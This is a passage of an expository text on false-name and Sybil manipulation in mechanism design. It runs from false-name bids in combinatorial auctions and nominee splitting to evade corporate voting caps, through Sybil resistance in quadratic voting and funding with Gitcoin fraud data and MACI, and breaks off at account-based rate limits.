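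Moulin introduced the condition that a rule resist such transfers. The proportional rule meets it, and so does equal division, which ignores claims. If the list of participants is fixed, nobody can gain under equal division by passing claims around. But a newcomer with a claim of zero also receives an equal share, so anyone who can add names to the list gains by doing so. Ju and colleagues prove that, with at least three potential participants, a rule resists merging and splitting exactly when it resists transfers, gives nothing for a claim of zero, and gives the others the same amount whether or not someone with a zero claim is present. Equal division fails the last two conditions. One person, one vote has the same weakness, so it needs an electoral roll to work well.

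### Bidding under false names

The seller in an auction doesn't know what the items are worth to the bidders, so the rules have to give bidders a reason to be honest about their values as well as their identities. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) covers auctions that sell several items at once and accept bids on combinations of them. In their terms, an auction is false-name-proof if each bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to state their true values under a single name.

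The standard design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which allocates the items to maximize the total of the bidders' stated values. Each winner pays the loss they cause the other bidders, which is the total value the others would have obtained without that winner, minus the total they obtain now. If each bidder uses only one identity, bidding their true values is their best strategy.

Suppose a rival bids 8 for two items together and nothing for either alone, while Ben values each item at 5. Under one name, Ben bids 10 for both and wins. The rival would have obtained 8 without Ben, so Ben pays 8 and gains 2. Now suppose Ben uses two names and bids 5 for a different item under each. Both bids win. Without the first bid, the rival would have won, and the other bidders, including Ben's second name, would have obtained 8 in total. With it, they obtain 5, the value of the second bid.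 Ben therefore pays 3 under the first name and, by the same calculation, 3 under the second. The total is 6 instead of 8 for the same two items.

False names can also change who wins. If Ben bids 8 under each name, the other bidders' total value is 8 whether or not any one of his names takes part, so he wins both items and pays nothing. He does so even if they are worth only 1 each to him and 8 together to the rival.

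Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give the items to the bidders who value them most, so replacing the VCG auction would not solve the problem. The proof requires only two items and a rival bidder who values the pair at 8.

1. Two real bidders each value a different item at 7. An efficient auction gives each their item, since 14 is more than 8. Each would also have won by stating a value just above 1, and an honest bidder never pays more than the stated value. So neither can pay more than about 1, or they would understate their value.
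2. One bidder values each item at 7. This bidder must pay no more than about 2 for both, or they would pose as the two bidders in the first case.
3. One bidder values each item at 3. The rival should win, since 8 is more than 6. But by claiming to value each item at 7, this bidder can win both for about 2.

An auction that prevents the false names in the second case therefore invites false values in the third.

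Yokoo and colleagues show that extra names don't help in a VCG auction if a new group of bidders always adds less value when more bidders are already present. One example is when the items are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In Ben's case, the problem was a rival who wanted both items or neither. If the rival had bid 4 for each item separately, Ben would have paid 8 whether he used one name or two. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) identifies a condition, subadditivity, that characterizes the allocation rules that can be false-name-proof.

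A second-price auction for a single item is Sybil-proof because the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an extra bid under another name can only raise the price. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms*, a post on the research forum of the blockchain project Arbitrum, reports that this is the only Sybil-proof rule that always gives the item to someone and makes honest bidding optimal. The result rules out lotteries, and the post treats Bitcoin's method of choosing who adds a block as a lottery. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, who take each miner's computing power as given and don't have miners report how much they value the reward.

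A seller of several items who insists on false-name-proofness must accept that some items will not go to the people who value them most. The simplest such auction sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose ten people each want a different one of ten items and value it at $99, while an eleventh wants all ten and values the set at $100. The eleventh wins, and the items produce $100 of value instead of $990. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that with $m$ items the bundle auction can guarantee only $1/m$ of the best possible value.

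Iwasaki and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the highest possible total value to bidders, provided it uses no randomness, treats all items alike and meets one technical condition. Under that condition, a bidder who is winning everything, and values it highly enough, still wins everything after the seller adds an item that nobody else wants. The limit is two thirds for two items and about 18% for ten. They also designed an auction that reaches this limit if each bidder wants only one particular item or combination. An ordinary sale may lose much less than this worst case, but a seller who knows nothing about the bidders and can't check who is behind the names can't guarantee more with such an auction.

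## Voting caps in early corporations and their evasion through nominees

Unlike an open network, a company keeps a register of its shareholders, but the register lists names, and a large shareholder can put some shares in the name of a friend who has agreed to vote as told. Large investors used such nominees to get around voting caps in Britain and the United States from at least the 1760s, and legislators tried a series of remedies.

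### Why charters limited large shareholders

The U.S. Congress chartered the Bank of North America at the end of 1781 to support the war against Britain. The bank gave shareholders one vote per share, a rule that became a political issue in Pennsylvania (Bodenhorn 2010, *Federal and State Commercial Banking Policy in the Federalist Era and Beyond*). The state assembly repealed the bank's charter in 1785, partly because the bank had lobbied against the state's plans to issue paper money. The bank's founder, Robert Morris, then won a seat in the assembly and fought to restore the charter.

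Assemblyman Smilie called one vote per share "highly dangerous" because large shareholders would tyrannize small ones. He asked whether his colleagues would accept a public election in which votes depended on wealth. Another opponent, William Findlay, worried more about people outside the bank. He warned that such charters created "little aristocracies" that would take over land, then trade, and finally the government. A cap on votes could therefore protect small investors from large ones and the public from a bank run by a few rich men.

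Morris conceded that six or seven large shareholders chose the directors, but he saw nothing wrong with it. He thought votes should follow property, and that a legislature that interfered with this might as well divide all the land equally. Bodenhorn notes the irony that the assemblymen who objected to votes based on wealth were elected by voters who had to meet a property requirement, although each voter got only one vote however rich he was.

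The assembly restored the charter and left the voting rule alone, but under pressure the shareholders adopted a bylaw that capped each shareholder's votes. In 1792 Massachusetts instead divided the capital of its new Union Bank into $8 shares so that more people could afford to invest. An earlier bank's shares had cost $400. Cheap shares spread ownership, but they don't limit how many a rich investor can buy. If a bank also caps votes, cheap shares make it less expensive to set up a nominee.

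### The scale of the Bank of the United States

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, took up the opponents' argument when he proposed a national bank in 1790. He thought one vote per share risked letting a few investors monopolize the bank's power and benefits, according to *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (Holdsworth and Dewey, 1910). The U.S. Congress's 1791 charter required more shares for each additional vote as a holding grew, and allowed no holder more than 30 votes.

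| Shares held | Shares needed for each further vote | Votes at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (one vote in all) | 1 |
| 3–10 | 2 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 4 | 10 |
| 31–60 | 6 | 15 |
| 61–100 | 8 | 20 |
| 101–200 | 10 | 30 |
| More than 200 | no further votes | 30 |

A holder of 200 shares thus had 30 votes if all the shares were in one name. The same shares split among 200 names gave 200 votes, because a holding of one share carried one vote. Even splitting them among 20 names, with ten shares each, gave five votes per name, or 100 in total.

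The charter applied the limit to any "person, co-partnership, or body politic," so a partnership couldn't claim a higher one. It also denied votes to shares that the holder had owned for less than three months. That would stop a shareholder from handing out shares the week before an election, but not from doing so at least three months ahead. Congress could have known this from British experience, since Parliament had been legislating against the practice for more than 20 years.

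### Splitting at the East India Company

The East India Company traded with Asia and, from the 1760s, collected the revenues of Bengal. Its shareholders, called proprietors, elected the directors and met in a General Court, the company's highest authority. The company tried several limits on their votes. *The Government of India* describes an early rule of one vote per £1,000 of stock, up to £10,000. A charter of 1698 lowered the stock needed for a first vote to £500 and the maximum to five votes per member. *The ‘Little Parliament’* (Bowen, 1991) reports that by the 1760s every proprietor with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however large the holding.

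Each proprietor who held at least £500 of stock had one vote, however large the holding. A proprietor with £10,000 could therefore control 20 votes instead of one by transferring £500 to each of 19 people who promised to vote as told and return the stock afterward. Contemporaries called this "splitting."

Using nominees to evade the voting cap became a major weapon in the fight between Robert Clive, who had come home rich from Bengal, and Laurence Sulivan, a leading director, over control of the East India Company and Clive's *jagir*, a grant of Indian land revenue that paid him a large income. Both sides must have known the method. *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766* (Bowen, 1987) cites a letter of February 1763 in which Sulivan explained it to the politician Lord Shelburne.

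Clive reportedly spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among nominees he trusted. This was enough for 200 votes if £100,000 was the stock's face value, but fewer if it was the price he paid and the stock was trading above face value. Two hundred votes would equal about 7% of the company's 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773, and a larger share of the votes cast, since some accounts held too little stock to qualify and not everyone voted.

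Other evidence points to a smaller holding. *Clive in the English Political World, 1761–64 (1948)* appears to credit Clive with £23,000 of stock in May 1763, shortly after that year's election. That would have been enough for 46 votes. Both figures may be right if Clive sold stock after the vote or if the smaller figure leaves out what his nominees held.

A reliable total for both sides is hard to establish because the nominees hid the real owners. Bowen notes that Clive's stock doesn't appear under his name in the company's ledgers, and that its extent has to be worked out from the papers of the attorneys who managed it. The British Library's catalogue of Clive's papers lists accounts from 1764 of his stock in other people's names, and a certificate for exactly £500 of stock bought by the Reverend William Maskelyne. The amount and the certificate's presence among Clive's papers suggest that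 Maskelyne was a nominee, but a man who wanted one vote of his own would also have bought £500.

The purpose of a hidden holding can be unclear. One biographer thought Clive bought heavily in 1766 to win elections. The historian Lucy Sutherland disagreed, and Bowen's article treats the purchases as speculation on a rising price.

### Six months' holding

In March 1764 Clive proposed that only people who had held their stock for four months should vote. Many of his own supporters had already held theirs that long, so the rule would have hurt his opponents more.

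In 1767, Parliament imposed a longer waiting period, requiring new stockholders in public trading companies in general to wait six months before voting. The Act described splitting stock just before important votes as a "most unfair and mischievous Practice." It made exceptions for stock acquired through inheritance or marriage, since such transfers were unlikely to be arranged to influence a dividend.

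The waiting period raised the identity cost, but perhaps not by much. Clive's attorneys had borrowed £54,600 at 5% a year in 1766. At that rate, borrowing £500 for six months cost £12 10s. Dividends covered at least part of the interest, so the main drawbacks were the risks that the stock's price would fall or that a nominee would change sides in the meantime.

The rule worked best against sudden disputes, because a faction could no longer create votes for one that had come up the week before. But the directors' election took place every April, so anyone who transferred stock by early October could have nominees ready to vote. Bowen's example of a splitting agreement is a letter from Clive to a Thomas Hill dated September 22, 1768, more than a year after the Act and a little over six months before the next election. The timing is consistent with Clive making his transfers earlier to satisfy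 the rule, though one letter doesn't show how common this was.

### Making the nominee the owner

The Regulating Act of 1773 raised the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000 and the waiting period to twelve months. It also required an oath, so a nominee who claimed to be the real owner committed perjury, and it set a forfeit of £1,000 for breaking the rules. The Act made a collusive transfer binding on the person who made it, so the nominee became the true owner of the stock.

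Splitting depends on the nominee's private promise to return the stock. If a court will enforce that promise, the splitter can use strangers as nominees. Under the 1773 rule, the splitter had no legal claim to the stock, so the nominee could keep it. Each nominee therefore stood to gain £1,000 by defecting, the same kind of temptation that can break up a ring of colluders.

If a shareholder with £10,000 of stock places £1,000 with each of nine nominees, and one nominee in 20 can be expected to keep the stock, the average loss is £450. The risk is lower with more trustworthy nominees, such as close relatives or people who depend on the shareholder for their jobs. So the rule did most to stop splitting on a large scale, because few people have a hundred friends they would trust with £1,000 each.

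The Act still left holders a reason to split their stock. Its new scale gave one vote for £1,000, two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000. Ten times as much stock therefore brought only four times as many votes, although Bowen calls this proportional voting. A holder of £10,000 could get ten votes instead of four by dividing the stock equally among ten names.

Still, the scale made splitting much less rewarding. Under the old rule, £10,000 of stock split among 20 names carried 20 times as many votes as it did under one name. Under the new rule, the best split carried two and a half times as many. Parliament had made nominees more expensive and their votes less valuable, but it had also taken the vote from honest proprietors with between £500 and £1,000.

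### The second Bank of the United States

The first Bank's charter expired in 1811. When the U.S. Congress chartered a second Bank in 1816, it copied the first Bank's voting scale, 30-vote maximum and three-month waiting period. But the new bank was much larger and its shares were cheaper, which made the same cap both stricter and easier to evade.

A shareholder in the First or Second Bank of the United States reached the maximum of 30 votes at 200 shares. That was 1% of the 20,000 shares available to private investors in 1791, at $400 each, but 0.07% of the 280,000 available in 1816, at $100 each. One subscriber could take up to 3,000 shares in the 1816 initial offering, and could raise their votes from 30 to 3,000 by registering each share under a different name.

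The rule for selling the shares also rewarded investors who split their applications across several names. If investors asked for more shares than were available, officials could not reduce any subscription while a larger one remained. The capped rule for dividing a bankrupt firm works the same way. Suppose 150 shares are available, one investor wants 200 and another wants 100. Each gets 75. If the first investor instead applies for 100 under each of two names, each of the three applications gets 50, so that investor ends up with 100 shares.

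A House committee investigated the bank and reported in January 1819 that the cap had failed. The judges of the bank's first elections had let a number of people cast more than 30 votes each by presenting themselves as attorneys for the registered owners of other shares. According to the committee, the judges and the bank's officers knew that these shares belonged to the voters themselves.

Proxy voting made this easier. The charter let shareholders living in the United States appoint someone else to vote for them, so the real owner could collect the nominees' proxies and cast every vote in person. The nominees didn't have to attend, and they had no chance to vote against the owner's wishes.

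Congress passed a law that March requiring anyone who offered more than 30 votes in total to swear that the shares they voted by proxy belonged to the people they represented. An owner could avoid the oath by spreading the proxies among several people with no more than 30 votes each, but this meant trusting more people. The committee's findings also suggest that new rules would have limited effect if election officials were willing to ignore violations.

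### A court refuses to look behind the register

In 1877, an English judge took the opposite approach from the 1773 Act in a suit by the investor John Pender against Lushington, the chairman of the Direct United States Cable Company. The company gave members one vote for every ten shares, up to 100 votes each, so shares beyond the first 1,000 carried no extra votes. Pender had registered shares in the names of several nominees and waited the required three months. He then proposed that the company work with its competitor, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company. He would have won with the nominees' votes, but Lushington refused to count them.

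Lushington's side argued that the cap applied to whoever really benefited from the shares. The judge, Sir George Jessel, decided that a "member" was a person on the register, and that the company had no right to ask for whom that person held the shares. The company's own rules required it to ignore trusts, in which one person holds property for another, and the Companies Act of 1862 kept trusts off the register. Jessel also thought a company could hardly operate otherwise, since it needed the register to know whom to invite to a meeting and whose votes to count. He ordered the company to accept the votes. Pender's motives did not matter, because a vote was a property right that its owner could use even to help a competitor.

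Under the decision, the cap legally applied to each registered identity rather than each owner. A member with 2,000 shares had 100 votes, but could have 200 by registering half the shares in a nominee's name, and the company could not object. Jessel's reasoning has the practical advantage of preventing a chairman from investigating share ownership only among his opponents. Lushington, the chairman in this case, was on the side that stood to lose the vote.

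### Why one vote per share prevailed

Most companies eventually adopted one vote per share, under which splitting a holding among nominees brings no extra votes. Evasion alone doesn't explain the change very well, because caps survived long after the problem was known. Parliament was already complaining about splitting in 1767, but Congress adopted a cap in 1791 and copied it in 1816, and the cable company still had one in the 1870s.

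The historian Colleen Dunlavy puts more weight on changing ideas about what a shareholder was. Early shareholders were members of a body and had something like citizenship in it. Voting power came to depend on how much money each shareholder had put in as people began to see the company mainly as an investment. The Pennsylvania debates fit this account well, since both sides treated the bank's elections as a model for the state's.

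In 2014, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler offered a more economic explanation. Many early companies ran banks, canals or turnpikes, and their shareholders were often local merchants who needed the service. An investor who gained control of the only canal in the area could overcharge everyone else, so the merchants wanted voting caps to protect themselves as customers. The caps became less useful once competition or public regulation protected customers, and once most shareholders were investors who never used the service. This would explain why people cared so much about control of the Bank of North America, which critics accused of favoring its own shareholders when it made loans.

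Bodenhorn thinks voting caps encouraged small investors but may have made it harder for entrepreneurs to attract outside capital. An investor with 200 shares in the Bank of the United States gained no votes by buying more. That mattered little to a bank with thousands of small subscribers, but a company that needed a few very large investors had good reason to drop the cap.

Evasion probably contributed to the decline of voting caps by making them less fair and less effective. Investors who obeyed the caps lost votes that others kept by using nominees, and small shareholders got less protection than the charter was meant to give them. But caps that were easy to evade also did less to discourage large investors, which may help explain why companies kept them for so long. Given the chronology, the other explanations are more likely to be the main causes, with evasion a further reason to drop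 a rule whose original purpose was fading.

### Counting linked shareholders as one

Some large companies still limited votes long afterward. In the early 2020s, the Swiss food company Nestlé barred any shareholder from registering with voting rights for more than 5% of its capital. Its articles of association counted companies linked by ownership, voting rights or management as a single shareholder, along with people who acted together to get around the limit. Anyone who wanted to vote had to declare that they had acquired the shares in their own name and for their own account, much as proprietors of the East India Company had to swear in 1773.

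Articles like these give a company the right to ask the question that Jessel ruled out for the cable company. The high threshold also makes nominees easier to notice. Five percent of Nestlé cost billions of Swiss francs, so a nominee with a holding near that size would attract attention, whereas nobody would have wondered how a Philadelphia shopkeeper came by a single $100 share. But the company still needs evidence of a secret agreement before it can count two investors as one.

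## Equal votes and matching funds when one person can register twice

An investor who uses nominees to evade a voting cap still has to own the extra shares. In an election that gives everyone one vote regardless of what they own, a person can get an extra vote just by registering under another name. Changing how the system adds up the votes doesn't solve this problem.

### Majority rule when extra votes are free

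A voting rule, like an auction, is false-name-proof if no one can gain by taking part under extra names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified the rules that have this property, treat all voters and all options alike, and never leave anyone worse off for having voted. With two options, the most responsive of these rules follows a unanimous vote and otherwise flips a coin, even if only one of 101 voters dissents.

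Suppose 100 people vote for A and only Carl votes for B. Carl could produce a tie by casting 99 more votes under false names, and a rule that treats the options alike must then give each an even chance. To leave Carl no reason to cheat, the rule must already give B at least an even chance when it is losing by 100 votes to one. A must also have at least an even chance, because it would have one with a single supporter, and further votes for A must not hurt it. The rule therefore has to flip a coin. This argument doesn't apply to a unanimous vote, because there is nobody on the other side to invent voters.

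*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) distinguishes Conitzer's condition from a weaker one, which covers only extra votes that copy the voter's own. Majority rule fails the weaker condition too, since Carl can change the outcome by casting copies of his own vote.

With more than two options, the best these rules can do is draw two at random, choose the one that every voter prefers, and flip a coin if the voters disagree. If there are three options, one that everybody ranks first still loses a third of the time because the draw leaves it out.

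### Charging for extra votes

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that the first vote is free and each further one costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If winning is worth $100 and an extra account takes $15 worth of effort, $c$ is 0.15. A false vote then doesn't pay as long as it raises the chance of winning by no more than 15 percentage points. The best rule goes right up to this limit. If both options have some votes, the one that leads by $d$ votes wins with probability

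$$\min\left(1, \tfrac{1}{2}+cd\right).$$

With $c = 0.15$, a one-vote lead wins 65% of the time, a two-vote lead 80%, a three-vote lead 95%, and a four-vote lead always. If $c$ is at least one half, the voting rule is ordinary majority rule.

In a large electorate, the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice, even when $c$ is small. Chance affects the outcome only if the lead is below $1/(2c)$ votes, a threshold that doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. With $c = 0.01$, the threshold is 50 votes. If a million voters are each equally likely to favor either option, the lead will be that small only about 4% of the time.

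The rule is hard to set because $c$ depends on how much a voter would gain from winning. For someone who would gain $1 million and can open an extra account for a dollar, $c$ is one millionth, and the rule can't choose the majority's option with certainty until that option leads by 500,000 votes. A designer has to set the rule for the voter with the most to gain, and usually doesn't know who that is.

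Groups are a further problem because their members can share the cost of false votes. Suppose $c$ is 0.15 and each side has two votes. If one supporter of A adds a false vote, A's chance rises by 0.15, which just covers the cost. If both supporters add one, A's chance rises by 0.30 and each still pays only 0.15. To deter groups of any size, a rule has to give each further vote less weight the more supporters an option has. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule of this kind, but its result depends very little on the votes. With $c = 0.1$, an option with twice as many supporters as its rival wins only about 57% of the time in a large electorate. This is a worst case, since it assumes that all the supporters can commit to paying equal shares, which thousands of strangers would find hard to organize.

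### Quadratic voting

Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting lets people buy votes, with money or with credits distributed equally, at a price of $v^2$ for $v$ votes. Each vote costs more than the last, and voters stop buying when the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many votes.

A voter who wants $v$ votes and has $n$ names can buy $v/n$ votes under each name. The voter pays $v^2/n^2$ per name, or $v^2/n$ in total. Ten votes cost 100 credits under one name, 20 under five names and 10 under ten.

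A voter with a fixed budget therefore gets $\sqrt{n}$ times as many votes, as under the square-root rule. A voter who can spend more gains even more, because the price of a vote resets with each name. Suppose the price is in dollars and each vote is worth $20 to the voter. Under one name, the voter buys ten votes, since the tenth costs $19 and the eleventh would cost $21. With five names, the same voter buys ten under each and casts 50, so the number of votes no longer measures how much the voter cares.

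Even with a fee for each account, large holders still get votes in proportion to their holdings, as under the square-root rule. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the balance of a wallet (a blockchain account) can avoid this. If a wallet with $m$ tokens gets any votes, someone with 1,000 times as many tokens can fill 1,000 such wallets, and fees only reduce the number of wallets by a constant factor.

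Bennett and colleagues also estimated what an attack would cost. For the ten most recent votes in each of five organizations governed by token holders, they calculated how much money an attacker would have needed to match all the votes cast. For the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, the average was $302.6 million with one vote per token, the usual rule in such organizations. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who spread the tokens over many wallets would have needed an average of $74,900, including transaction fees. The same sum in a single wallet would have bought 0.4% of the votes needed.

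These are calculations about past votes, and nobody carried out the attacks. They also assume that only the attacker splits. If large honest holders also split, the result would be close to one vote per token, and an attack would again cost millions.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues extended the idea from votes to donations. If donor $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

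$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2,$$

and a sponsor pays the difference between this amount and the gifts. A single gift of $100 produces $100 and attracts no match. The same $100 given as 100 gifts of $1 produces $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

The formula favors small gifts so heavily because it is meant to solve the free-rider problem. People deciding whether to support free software, for example, tend to consider only their own benefit, so the software gets too little money. Under quadratic funding, a self-interested donor keeps giving until one more dollar of funding is worth $\sqrt{c_i}/\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}$ dollars to that donor. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to all the donors together, which means the level of funding is efficient.

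Expanding the square shows that the match is the sum of $\sqrt{c_i c_j}$ over every pair of different donors, with each pair counted twice. With 100 gifts of $1, there are 4,950 pairs and each adds $2. The sponsor pays this match to reward agreement between people, but one person who registers under 100 names and gives $1 from each produces the same match.

Because sponsors have limited money, Buterin and colleagues propose paying a fraction $\alpha$ of the formula's amount plus $1-\alpha$ of the gifts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a fraudster gives her own project $1 under each of 20 names. She pays $20, and the project receives $0.1 \times 400 + 0.9 \times 20 = 58$ dollars. Buterin and colleagues put the return at $40 because their example leaves out the share of the gifts. They conclude that a fraudster needs more than $1/\alpha$ names, here ten, to profit. With both parts included, two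 names are enough, since gifts of $2 bring in $2.20.

Another way to limit the cost is to fix the size of the matching pool and divide it in proportion to the matches the formula produces. False donors then take money from other projects. Suppose two projects with 100 donors of $1 each share a pool of $10,000, so each gets $5,000. If the owner of one adds 100 false donors of $1, that project's match under the formula rises from $9,900 to $39,800. Its share of the pool grows to about $8,000, leaving the other project about $2,000. The owner also gets the $100 back, because it went to their own project.

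### False donors at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, divides its matching pools this way. It distributed $38,000 in its first round in 2019 and $4.4 million in its fifteenth, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. As the sums grew, Gitcoin began looking for accounts that belonged to the same person and ignoring them when it calculated the match. The table shows what Gitcoin found in five rounds in 2021 and 2022, according to its *GR15 Fraud Report* and *GR14 Governance Brief*.

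| Round | Accounts excluded | Estimated share of Sybil accounts | Donated money from excluded accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5% | 6% | not reported |
| 12 | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| 13 | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| 14 | 36% | 22% | 19% |
| 15 | 23% | not reported | 17% |

The estimates come from people who examined random samples of accounts, but most exclusions were automatic. In round 14, human reviewers flagged 641 of the 16,073 excluded accounts, fixed rules flagged 6,074, and a machine-learning model flagged the other 9,358. One sign of a Sybil account was many repeated donations to the same project.

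The estimate for that round was about 9,900 Sybil accounts. Even if Gitcoin caught every one of them, more than 6,000 of the accounts it excluded, or 38%, were not Sybil by its own reviewers' standard. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000. The reviewers could be wrong too, since they had to infer from an account's behavior who controlled it. Gitcoin also replaced its detection model before round 15, so changes between rounds don't necessarily reflect changes in cheating.

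Many of the false donors in round 14 hoped that projects would later give free tokens to past supporters, and they donated from several accounts to collect several shares. Their donations distorted the match even though these donors weren't trying to gain from the matching pool.

In round 15, the exclusions raised matching funds by more than $1,000 for 68 projects and lowered them by more than $1,000 for 26. Gitcoin took this as a sign that a few bad actors were drawing money away from many projects. That seems plausible, but if the error rate was similar to round 14's, some projects would have lost money because Gitcoin mistakenly excluded their honest donors.

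Gitcoin's investigators also reported a ring of 33 projects with $250,000 in total matching funds. Most rounds cap the share of the pool that any one project can receive, but an owner with several projects can collect up to the cap for each one. Shareholders can get around a cap on votes in the same way, by splitting their shares among nominees.

### Discounting donors who give alike

Because the match is a sum over pairs of donors, a fund can pay less for pairs that often give to the same projects, without deciding which accounts are false. Pairwise-bounded matching multiplies each pair's term in the sum by $M/(M+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the pair's $\sqrt{c_i c_j}$ over all projects and $M$ is a limit the fund chooses. Gitcoin used a pairwise bound for the official results of its seventh round, according to *Pairwise coordination subsidies*.

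Suppose $M$ is $25. If two accounts each give $100 to the same project, $S$ is 100 and the fund pays a fifth of the usual match, or $40 instead of $200. The pair can't attract more than $50 in matching funds, however much they give. If 100 accounts each give $1, $S$ is 1 for each pair, and the match falls from $9,900 to about $9,500. The bound stops a few accounts from extracting large sums, but it barely reduces the match for many accounts giving small amounts, which is what an attacker would use if accounts were cheap.

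Gitcoin later adopted cluster matching, which *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) calls connection-oriented quadratic funding. It sorts donors into groups by the projects they support. A donor who gives half of their money to a project belongs to that project's group with a weight of one half. To calculate a project's match, the fund goes through all pairs of groups. For each pair, it leaves out donors who belong to both groups, adds up the weighted gifts from the remaining donors in each group, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.

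Suppose four donors each give $10 to a library and $10 to one other project. Ordinary quadratic funding gives the library a match of $120 whatever the other projects are. Under cluster matching, before scaling to the pool, the match depends on them:

- If all four donors chose the same other project, the library gets no match.
- If two chose a museum and two chose a park, it gets $20. The museum's supporters count for $2 \times 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 10$ dollars and so do the park's. The square root of $10 \times 10$ is 10, and the fund counts the pair of groups once in each order.
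- If each donor chose a different project, it gets $60.

Donors who give only to the library don't add to its match at all.

An attacker can respond by having each false account support a different second project. Gitcoin rejected an earlier scheme, which grouped donors by their exact list of projects, because tiny gifts were enough to make false accounts look independent. The weights make this more expensive. If four false accounts each give $10 to the library and ten cents to a different second project, the library's match is $1.19. To get the full $60, the attacker has to give the other projects $40 in total, which is a loss unless the attacker owns those projects too.

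This protection also reduces matching funds for honest communities. If everyone in a small town supports the library and the fire brigade, their donations look like those of one person with many names. One of the eight round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that donors lost some of their match when they had watched the same projects deliver and independently reached the same conclusion. Half of the managers worried that people would have less reason to take part because a donation no longer reliably attracted a match.

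Miller and colleagues consider some of this discount deliberate, because friends who donate for each other's sake also attract more matching money than their own benefit justifies. Six of the eight managers interviewed thought ordinary quadratic funding favored popular or well-marketed projects too much, and all eight thought cluster matching distributed money better. Of the 38 rounds on the platform since late 2023, 32 used cluster matching alone or blended with the older formula. These choices are better evidence than the few interviews, but they only show what organizers preferred and don't measure how many false donors the formula stopped.

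By 2025, quadratic funding was one of several methods organizers could choose for Gitcoin's 24th round. Giveth, which ran two of the round's matching pools, required donors to have a minimum score from Passport, a service that collects evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. Gitcoin's Grants Lab unit dissolved in mid-2025, and the organization's token holders took over its essential work. Gitcoin approved a budget of about $1.05 million for 2026, and its members were still discussing its governance in August 2026.

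### Bribes and secret ballots

Bribing real donors has the same effect on a matching fund as inventing fake ones. If a project's owner gives 100 strangers $1 each to donate to the project and pays each of them 50 cents to do it, the owner gets the $100 back through the project, spends $50 on bribes, and gains a match of $9,900 before scaling.

An attacker will either create false identities or pay real people to cooperate, whichever is cheaper. If strict checks raise the cost of a false identity to $50 but people will cooperate for 50 cents, the attack still costs 50 cents per name. The same applies to quadratic voting, where people who hardly care about the issue have little reason to refuse a small payment for their vote.

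The line between a bribe and a thank-you gift isn't always clear. In round 14, some Gitcoin projects offered donors digital badges or special status in a chat group, and Gitcoin asked for a clearer policy on such exchanges. It also found people paying influencers to predict that a project would reward its donors with tokens.

Ordinary elections use secret ballots against bribery. A voter can take the money and vote as they like, so a buyer has little reason to pay. Votes on a blockchain are usually public, which lets the buyer check. MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is a voting system that restores secrecy, and it was among the options for Gitcoin's 24th round. It works as follows:

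1. Each eligible voter registers a public key.
2. The voter signs a ballot with the matching private key and encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it.
3. The voter can secretly switch to a new key with another encrypted message. The coordinator then ignores ballots signed with the old one.
4. The coordinator counts the valid ballots and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check the count without seeing the ballots.

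A voter who has taken a bribe can switch keys and show the buyer a ballot signed with the old key, and the buyer can't tell whether that ballot counted.

MACI doesn't stop Sybil attacks, because someone who runs 100 accounts holds all the keys and doesn't need proof of how those accounts voted. It therefore relies on a separate check of who may register. MACI also doesn't stop a buyer from promising $5 to every voter if a project wins, since the buyer only needs to see the public result. If a seller lets the buyer register the key, the seller has no key to change the vote with later. The coordinator can read the ballots, so a corrupt one could tell the buyer how each person voted, though it couldn't falsify the count.

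Secrecy also makes false accounts harder to find. Cluster matching and Gitcoin's investigators both relied on data showing which accounts supported which projects. With MACI, only the coordinator could look for accounts that vote alike.

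## Account quotas, rate limits and the price of an extra account

A person who wants extra votes, matching funds or free trials usually has to open extra accounts. Vendors sell what is needed to register, and their published prices can be used to estimate the cost of an extra identity at many online services.

### What the software counts

A service enforces a quota by counting a user's requests and refusing more once the count reaches the limit. The simplest rate limit resets the count every minute, so a user limited to 60 requests a minute can send 60 just before the reset and another 60 just after it. A common alternative is an allowance that refills steadily, for instance by one request a second up to a maximum of 60.

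Someone with many identities can get around either version, so it matters more what the service attaches the counter to.

| Counter attached to | How one entity gets several | Honest users it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Registers again with a new email address | People with separate work and private accounts |
| Network address | Sends requests through other people's connections | Everyone in a school or office that shares an address |
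| Phone number | Rents numbers | Families that share a phone, and people without one |
| Device | Uses more devices, or software that imitates them | People who use a library's computers |
| Payment card | Uses virtual or stolen cards | People without a card |

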